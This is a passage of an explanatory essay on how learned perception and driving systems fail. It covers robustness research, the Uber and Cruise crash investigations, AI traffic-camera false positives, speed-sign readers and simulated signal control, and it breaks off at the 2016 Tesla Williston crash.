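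A major reason was probably what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. An alteration can therefore hide a sign only if it defeats every attempt to recognise it. If each attempt failed with a probability of 84.8 per cent, independently of the others, ten attempts in a row would all fail only about 19 per cent of the time. Successive frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher, but the memory clearly helps. The drawback is that the system can also keep a false sign in memory.

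The objection about distance and commercial design was therefore largely correct about how often these attacks succeed, but production systems are not immune. Sign readers also make mistakes in ordinary traffic without any tampering.

### Flashing lights and unstable detections

The flashing lights on emergency vehicles can accidentally disrupt a system that detects cars. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu described the effect in 2024, and Feldman, Shams and colleagues examined it further in *PaniCar* (2025). They filmed cars near active emergency lights and found that a detector's confidence rose and fell with the flashes, at times dropping below the threshold for reporting a car.

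The study covered four detectors, seven commercial driver-assistance systems and 14 lighting patterns. A series of Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles prompted the work, but an experiment of this kind cannot establish what caused any one crash. It does show that the standard single-image test misses a kind of failure in which a detector may find the car in most frames but still lose it repeatedly during an approach.

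Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured this kind of instability for stop signs. The team, from the US standards institute NIST, ran five general-purpose detectors in the CARLA simulator while a car approached a sign at 30 mph. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and to stay above that level afterwards.

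Recognition worked well in many of the roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the weather conditions, fog and darkness impaired it most. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. In another scenario, with rain and darkness added, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A planner that starts braking for a sign could release the brakes during such a dip.

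A human driver may also see a half-hidden sign late, so the delay alone is not peculiar to networks. No car on the road uses the average of five detectors, and a memory for signs would smooth out some of the dips. However, the test was lenient in one respect, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for the scenarios with rain, although they put the distance on wet asphalt at about 51 metres. Their limited tests with a real vehicle showed a similar loss of performance.

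### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of modern networks have the same structure as that of Pomerleau's van, which steered by the grass. A network that has mostly seen cows on pasture may rely on the grass and miss a cow on a beach. Detecting this requires a test that separates the cue from the object, because the cows in a random test split stand on pasture too.

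When Alcorn and colleagues trained a classifier on unusual poses of 30 objects, the error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On new objects of the same kinds, it was still 89.2 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned what those particular objects look like from many angles, but not how to recognise, for example, buses in general.

Shortcut learning explains how a network can score high on tests and still make simple mistakes, but it does not predict which cue the network has picked up. Pomerleau could discover that his network relied on grass by looking at the connections of five units. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, and after a failure such as the yellow moon, it is easy to think of a plausible shortcut but hard to prove that the network used it.

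### Equal scores, different behaviour

Rambo and Chauffeur had almost the same usual error, but Rambo failed mostly in fog and Chauffeur mostly in rain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such differences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if many different settings of the weights satisfy it equally well, so that the training data and the test score do not determine which one the engineers get.

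The two contest entries also differed in design, which could account for the contrast. D'Amour and colleagues ruled out design differences by training copies of the same network that differed only in the random seed, a number engineers rarely think about. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images. The copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied far more on some kinds of degraded images, such as pixelated ones.

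Underspecification helps to explain why Pei and colleagues could find so many disagreements between networks that all scored above 99.9 per cent. It also means that a retrained network can pass the same tests as its predecessor and fail where its predecessor did not. It does not explain why networks so often fail on the same inputs. For the median object, the older classifier AlexNet also misclassified 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. Both had learned from the same photographs, which rarely show a vehicle on its roof, so a gap in that data is the likelier cause of these shared errors.

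### High confidence far from the training data

An error would matter less if the network's confidence dropped whenever the scene was unfamiliar. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that one common type, the ReLU network, lacks this property. Each of its units passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each label's raw score is therefore a linear function of the input within any region where the same units are active.

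Suppose someone takes an input and multiplies all its values by a growing number t. Beyond some point the set of active units stops changing, and from there on:

raw score of a label = t × slope for that label + constant

As an input becomes less like the training data, the label whose score has the steepest slope gains a steadily larger lead, and the network's confidence in it approaches 100 per cent, unless two labels tie for the steepest slope. With two labels, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73 per cent, a lead of 5 gives 99.3 per cent and a lead of 10 gives 99.995 per cent.

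The theorem has limited bearing on cameras because pixel values have a maximum, so t cannot grow indefinitely. An image of an overturned bus shows something unusual, but its pixel values are ordinary. Alcorn and colleagues found that typical confidence was lower for wrong answers (0.21) than for right ones (0.41), although many wrong answers also had high confidence. As a remedy for images, Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to report low confidence on random noise and similar inputs. This lowers the network's confidence on noise but does not guarantee low confidence on every strange road scene or on images from a camera blinded by glare.

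Classifiers also make confident errors on ordinary photographs. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a standard classifier gets wrong. Han and Zhang (2025) point out in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* that a network can fail on familiar data and succeed on unfamiliar data, so an alarm for unfamiliar scenes can miss errors and flag correct results. They trained a second network to predict when an image classifier would be wrong. It learned most from images with tiny deliberate alterations, and this training also helped it predict errors on ordinary and degraded photographs. However, such a monitor is also a learned component and can miss kinds of error that were absent from its training examples.

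## The Uber and Cruise crashes, 2018 to 2023

Laboratory tests of recognition networks leave out the software that acts on the networks' output, much of which engineers have written by hand. Three crashes between 2018 and 2023 left unusually detailed records of how the parts of a driving system worked together. In all three, the sensors detected the person or vehicle ahead seconds before impact.

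### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at 9.58 pm, at a point with no pedestrian crossing, when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel as safety operator, to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

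According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The class determined the object's assumed goal. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. To forecast a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had previously detected it. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored this history and started again.

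The Volvo was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
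| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it had only one position for her, which could not show which way she was moving, so it forecast that she would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software forecast that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or cyclist would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these forecasts put her in front of the Volvo, so the software did not brake.

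The discarded history explains only part of the error. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system consistently classified the object as a bicycle, which was a fair description of part of what the lidar was measuring. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, yet the system still predicted that the object would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the object's assumed goal than to its sideways movement, although the NTSB cautions that the forecasts also depended on factors its table leaves out.

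The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The software assumed no goal for such a pedestrian. It could still predict the person's path across the road from their measured speed, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, so an intermittent correct classification would have helped little.

In one passage, the NTSB says this gap in the design is why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but it does not explain how an assumption about behaviour could affect a label. Its later analysis is more convincing, and lists the wrong label, the discarded history and the missing goal as separate causes of the wrong forecast.

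Uber knew that people crossed there, but its software made no allowance for it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians in the middle of a block, and Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies. The failure was also unlike a human driver's. In a test four days after the crash, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

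It is less certain which parts of the system were learned, because the NTSB mentions machine learning only as a general feature of such systems. A learned component probably produced the changing labels, since neural networks were the usual tool for this kind of classification by 2018, but the NTSB does not confirm this. The goals, the treatment of history and the limits on braking were design rules, and the first two turned an unstable label into a wrong forecast. It is unknown whether a neural network or ordinary code calculated the paths.

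### The braking rules and the safety operator

When Herzberg was partly in the Volvo's lane, its software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds before impact, this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

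After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and start to slow gently. Uber had ruled out braking hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. Within Uber's limits, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed, which might have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. A car with these limits would have needed a correct forecast earlier to avoid hitting her.

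The operator could have compensated for the software's errors, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause.

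Uber's decisions had left few other safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors could check on operators through an in-car camera but rarely did. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

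The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. When Uber resumed in December 2018, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car. By then its software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any point on the road, and braked in an emergency without the earlier delay. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and set up a separate safety department.

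Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because this version also labelled her correctly, the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have helped on their own.

Regulators changed less after the Uber crash. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate them. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the NTSB noted that Arizona still had no process for approving automated vehicle tests on safety grounds.

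### The bus with a hidden front section, March 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 23 March 2023, one drove into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt, according to TTNews' *GM Cruise Recalls 300 Robotaxis After Crash*.

The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the steps that led to the crash:

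1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car's perception system detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from the sensors.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software forecast that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car therefore started to brake too late.

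The perception system had recognised the bus correctly, and the rear section of an articulated bus does normally follow the front one. But the software gave more weight to an outdated forecast for the front section, which it could no longer detect, than to newer measurements showing the rear section slowing in plain view. A human driver would have reacted to the rear section. In Tempe, by contrast, the software had discarded history that it needed.

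A software update on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, had introduced the fault. Cruise reported that all 300 of its driving systems running the affected versions had it. Copies of the same program will generally make the same forecast from the same sensor data, so a single crash was enough to show that the whole fleet had a defect, whereas one human driver's misjudgement of a bus is little evidence about other drivers. Cruise could also repair the whole fleet at once, and it installed a corrected version two days after the crash.

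Cruise left the field for the cause of the defect empty on the recall form, but elsewhere in the form it attributed the defect to prediction. A deep neural network handled prediction in Cruise's cars by October of that year, if not earlier, so a learned cause is slightly more likely than not. However, a hand-written rule for tracking hidden objects could have produced the same error, and the two-day repair fits a changed rule at least as well as a retrained network.

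Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day, as the agency's crash-reporting order required, and filed the recall voluntarily. The recall documents list no change at the company beyond the new software. State regulators kept expanding Cruise's permissions until August, when a robotaxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then told Cruise to halve its fleet.

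### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's most serious crash began with another car. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with Exponent's redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines into one.

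At 9.29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets, with the Cruise car on the right. A woman was crossing the street at the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise's prediction network correctly forecast that the woman would be out of the car's lane in time. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane, which Koopman thinks may have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians. The forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them, but the system didn't use this information because it checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own.

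The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, and she then fell into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car. By then the Cruise car's software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. The car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before contact, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

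Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman notes that, by Exponent's own calculations, a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane, would have stopped the car in time. A command at that moment would have left no time to recognise her. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras, so a system that treated a collision in the next lane as a danger could have braked soon enough. On this point, Exponent's figures support Koopman's view better than Exponent's conclusion. Exponent's judgement that a human driver would probably have hit her too is easier to accept, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

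### The misread collision and the pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response based on what the car had hit, where it had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. To locate the impact, it used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

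The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. After a side impact, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software stopped the car only because it treated a rear wheel turning differently from the others as a malfunction. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have driven on for up to 30 metres. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds,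 but by then it was already moving.

This was clearly not a failure typical of human drivers. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The pedestrian's label mattered less in the Cruise crash than in Tempe. Exponent found that the unstable classification did not affect the choice of response, because the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The error that mattered was in her position. It came from object tracking, and Cruise's redactions leave too little information to show how far a neural network was responsible. Engineers presumably wrote the fixed ranking of collision types and responses, the mislabelled lane edge was stored data, and the prediction network did not choose the pull-over. At most, then, a learned component likely contributed to the dragging.

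Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense. The parts had worked as designed in a situation the design did not cover. Koopman notes that Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

The situation was rare. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance was between 0.05 and 0.5, so it is not surprising that the fault went unnoticed for two years. Even a much longer period of ordinary driving might not have revealed it. Cruise updated the software and said that the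 new version would have kept the car where it was.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The dragging was a technical failure, but Cruise lost its California permits largely because of what it told officials afterwards. At 3.45 am, an engineer posted in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials that day.

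According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to let officials ask about it. They did not bring up the dragging in their first meetings with the DMV and NHTSA. In three of the day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. NHTSA received a copy within hours, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

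Cruise gave journalists a clip that ended before its car reached the woman. Its executives were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. They kept giving the press this incomplete account after they learned that the car had dragged her.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive its regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Cruise accepted the finding that it had failed to explain what happened, and that finding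 is stronger than the one about intent.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, and in December the Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to show why it should not be penalised. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM had largely let Cruise run itself, but now replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a press report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The company resumed automated driving under human supervision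 on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

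## Errors in traffic cameras, sign readers and signal control since 2018

Road equipment also uses learned components, for example in cameras that detect traffic offences. Their errors rarely injure anyone, but they can lead to fines for innocent people. These errors are often easier to study than crashes, because the camera's photograph shows what was in front of it.

### A bus advertisement, a shirt and an empty hand

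In November 2018, a camera system at a crossing in Ningbo, China, recorded Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, as a jaywalker. Tang (2018), in Caixin Global, reported that the system had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus. Her picture then appeared on a huge street screen that displays people caught jaywalking, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

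Such a system has to detect a person crossing on red and then match the person's face with a stored photograph. It matched the face correctly but mistook a printed face for a pedestrian. A sharp advertising portrait is probably easier to match than the face of someone hurrying across a road. Anyone who looked at the whole scene would presumably have noticed the bus, so either nobody checked the picture before it was displayed or the check failed. The police identified the cause when they admitted the error. They deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system, but Engadget (2018) found it unclear what they could have changed.

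In 2021, a camera that reads number plates in a bus lane in Bath, England, photographed a woman walking in the lane in a top printed with the word "knitter". Bath council then sent a £90 fine to David and Paula Knight in Surrey, whose car had the similar plate KN19 TER (Shah, 2021, *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top*).

The word and the plate share five of their seven characters. British plates of this type have two letters, two digits and three letters, and plate readers often use the format to settle doubtful characters. If this one did, the format would have favoured a 1 over the letter I and a 9 over the first T, and so may have contributed to the misreading. The woman's bag strap also seems to have contributed, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021).

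The council fined David Knight, but the photograph printed on the notice showed no car. Whoever approved the notice had not looked at the photograph carefully, if at all. The council cancelled the fine. The evidence points to an error by the plate reader, but plate readers are older than deep networks, so this one may not have been a learned component.

Dutch police use the MONOcam system to catch drivers who hold a phone. The system's software finds and reads a number plate, finds the windscreen above it, and searches the driver's side for hands, electronic devices and phone holders, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. In October 2023 the system photographed Tim Hanssen with one hand at the side of his head. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, he was fined €380 plus €9 in costs, but he said he was only scratching his head.

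In this case a person had checked the photograph and approved the fine, according to Jacaranda FM's *Motorist claims he was incorrectly fined by AI-traffic camera*. Hanssen at first thought the picture showed him on the phone, and noticed that his hand was empty only when he looked more closely. A reviewer who expects to see a phone can easily make the same mistake.

Hanssen, who works on image-analysis software, explained that the network had produced a false positive (Boing Boing, 2024). He suggested training it on more pictures of empty-handed drivers. That would help if the network had learned a shortcut, such as treating any hand beside an ear as a sign of a phone. The evidence is his own account and the photograph, and he was still contesting the fine when the story appeared, so the cause is likely at best.

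A woman in 's-Hertogenbosch reported a similar error in July 2025, saying she had been holding an ice pack to her face after having a wisdom tooth removed (PetaPixel, *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone*, 2025). Earlier that year, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that new phone cameras would operate 24 hours a day and that prosecutors expected far more fines. Taking more photographs will produce more errors even if the error rate stays the same.

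### Why most flags can be false

A camera that classifies nearly every driver correctly can still be wrong about most of the drivers it flags. In an invented example, 1,000,000 drivers pass a camera and 1 in 500 is holding a phone. The network flags 90 per cent of the drivers holding a phone and 1 per cent of the others, so it flags 1,800 drivers correctly and 9,980 wrongly.

- 2,000 drivers are holding a phone, and the network flags 1,800 of them.
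- 998,000 drivers are not, and the network flags 9,980 of them.

Of the 11,780 flagged drivers, about 85 per cent have done nothing wrong. In general, if p is the share of drivers who commit the offence, d the share of offenders whom the network flags, and f the share of innocent drivers whom it flags:

share of flags that are false = f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + d × p)

Reducing f to 0.1 per cent lowers the share of flags that are false to about 36 per cent, which is still far too high for automatic fines. The assumed rarity is realistic for at least one offence, since a trial in Victoria, Australia, found one driver in 667 without a seatbelt, according to Cities Today.

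Two Australian audits show how many of the software's flags human reviewers confirm. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) covers 31.4 million vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers 2024. Both camera programmes check for phone use and missing seatbelts. Queensland counts assessments rather than vehicles because its software can assess one photograph for both offences.

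| Stage | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles | Queensland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software examines | 1,000 | 208.4 million |
| Software flags for human review | 147 | 2.7 million |
| Contractor's staff pass on | 7 | 137,000 |
| Authorities fine | 6 | 114,000 |

In both states, about 4 per cent of flags led to a fine. In Queensland, the contractor's staff rejected flags equal to 1.2 per cent of all assessments, close to the invented false-positive rate. In Victoria, the equivalent figure was 14 per cent of vehicles.

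Some rejected flags were not errors by the network, because reviewers in Victoria also reject images that are too unclear to serve as evidence. Queensland accepts a high number of reviews while it improves the software. The number of offences that the software misses is harder to establish, because Victoria's privacy rules require most images the software rejects to be deleted within 24 hours.

Keeping wrongful fines rare depends heavily on the human reviewers. If all 140 images rejected by the contractor's staff in Victoria were harmless, the whole chain of reviewers could let through only about one harmless image in 2,300 to keep wrongful fines below 1 per cent of the total. A 1 per cent error rate would still mean roughly 1,900 wrongful fines out of 188,493.

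Victoria therefore uses several checks. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, one employee takes a first look at each image, two others then judge it independently, and the police make the final decision. The two reviewers' errors are related because they look at the same picture. Hanssen's raised hand could mislead both of them, as could a wallet, which the contractor mentioned to the auditors as an object easily mistaken for a phone. If each reviewer wrongly approved one harmless image in 50, both would therefore approve more than the one in 2,500 expected if their errors were unrelated.

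The Victorian auditors concluded that the review process worked as intended but found weaknesses in the supervision of the software. Because records were missing, the responsible department could not be certain which version its cameras had used from March 2024 until it approved a new one in December 2025. An error rate measured in that period therefore can't be tied to a particular version of the network. The department also relied on the contractor's figures for some performance targets without checking them.

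The number of fines withdrawn is a poor measure of how often the cameras err. Western Australia withdrew about 2,050 of more than 53,000 seatbelt fines, or nearly 4 per cent, in the first six months of its camera programme, according to Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. CarExpert reported that the state's road safety minister told ABC Radio some of the waivers were for people who had received several fines in quick succession before they knew about the cameras. Some people also pay a wrongful fine without looking at the photograph, so those errors are not counted.

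### Speed signs meant for someone else

Cars now read signs too, and European law effectively requires it. Since 7 July 2024, every newly registered car in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit from camera images, map data or both and warns a driver who exceeds it. The driver can switch off the warning sound, but the car must turn it back on at each start, according to Schwarzer's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*. In some cars, the system also slows the vehicle to the new limit unless the driver overrides it, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

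A common mistake by sign readers, even with unaltered signs, is to read a sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road or vehicle. A Honda manual on ManualsLib warns about speed limit signs at junctions with side roads. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* mentions signs between a main road and an exit, and signs attached to other vehicles. Some lorries have a round sticker on the back that shows their own speed limit and looks much like a road sign. The network may have learned only to find a number inside a red ring, so it may not recognise, as a driver would, that the sticker applies only to the lorry.

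These failures are clearly non-human in the sense used here, but the manufacturers have listed them. The European Union also expected errors. In its rules, it mentions damaged, misplaced and ambiguous signs, describes the technology as a "best-effort" system, and leaves the driver responsible for keeping to the speed limit.

To be approved, a car must display the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance of a test drive and 80 per cent of the distance on each of three types of road, according to an answer to the Dutch parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official gazette. The test drive covers 250 miles.

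Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three production cars for about 4,500 miles and counted how often each displayed the right speed limit when the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
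| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

An invented example shows why the two measures differ. If the speed limit changes 20 times in 100 miles and the car shows the wrong limit for half a mile after five of the changes, it is wrong for 2.5 miles, so it scores 97.5 per cent by distance but 75 per cent at the changes. The long stretches between signs raise the score by distance, although drivers need the system most when the limit changes.

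*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the United Kingdom, such as 5 or 100 mph. If the cruise control also uses the reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommended that the software filter out such values. Such a rule is sensible, but it cannot stop a car from applying a side road's legal 30-mph limit to the main road.

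Three cars are a small sample, and the scores do not distinguish the camera network's errors from errors in the map data. The Tesla, for example, had trouble with electronic signs and also in rural areas where its map data was weaker. KFV's *Assistierte Fahrfunktionen auf Landstraßen* (2024) reports 262 safety-critical events in about 36 hours of test drives in Austria with three cars. Lane-keeping functions accounted for about 40 per cent of them, and sign recognition was another frequent source.

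Al-Ani told Auto Express that people switch the speed warning off because of errors like these. A car can therefore pass the approval test with a warning that its driver switches off at the start of every trip. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has begun checking speed limit information during drives on real roads.

### Traffic signals trained in simulation

Researchers have also trained neural networks to control traffic signals. The network typically receives the number of vehicles waiting on each approach to a junction, counted by cameras or wire loops under the road, and chooses which approach gets the next green light. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for waiting vehicles. They use a simulator because a half-trained network would cause long queues on a real street.

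If one of the loops fails and reports zero vehicles, a network trained only with working detectors may keep that approach on red while cars wait, because a count of zero always meant an empty road during training. Conventional controllers commonly have a written rule for this fault and act as if a vehicle were always waiting at the broken detector. Engineers can prepare a network by switching off simulated detectors at random, much as Pomerleau spoiled the grass in his training images. In both cases, they have to anticipate the kind of fault, and a detector stuck at a plausible number is harder to notice than one stuck at zero.

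The effects of differences between real and simulated traffic can also accumulate. In another invented example, a light is green for 20 seconds of each 90-second cycle, and simulated cars cross the stop line every 2 seconds, so ten can get through. Nine arrive per cycle, so the queue always clears. If real drivers need 2.5 seconds each, only eight get through and the queue grows by one car per cycle, or 40 cars in an hour. The network can correct this by lengthening the green, but its training may have included few such queues. Once the queue blocks the previous junction, the network may be in a situation that the simulator never produced.

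Learned control of traffic signals is still mainly a research subject. Most signals follow fixed timetables or written rules that respond to detectors. SCOOT and SCATS, adaptive systems used in many cities, adjust timings with formulas designed by engineers. Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate device that prevents conflicting green lights, so a bad choice by a learned controller would normally cause delays rather than a collision.

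## Tesla's driver assistance, 2016 to 2026

A driver supervising a driver-assistance system may have only a second or two to notice and correct an error, whereas the people who check a traffic camera's flags can study each photograph. Tesla has sold two such systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot holds a set speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. FSD also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2, so the human remains the driver.

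### Williston, 7 May 2016

Near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car ran under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact sheared off its roof and killed its driver. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness said that nothing blocked either driver's view, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, and the Tesla's driver took no action, according to Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*.

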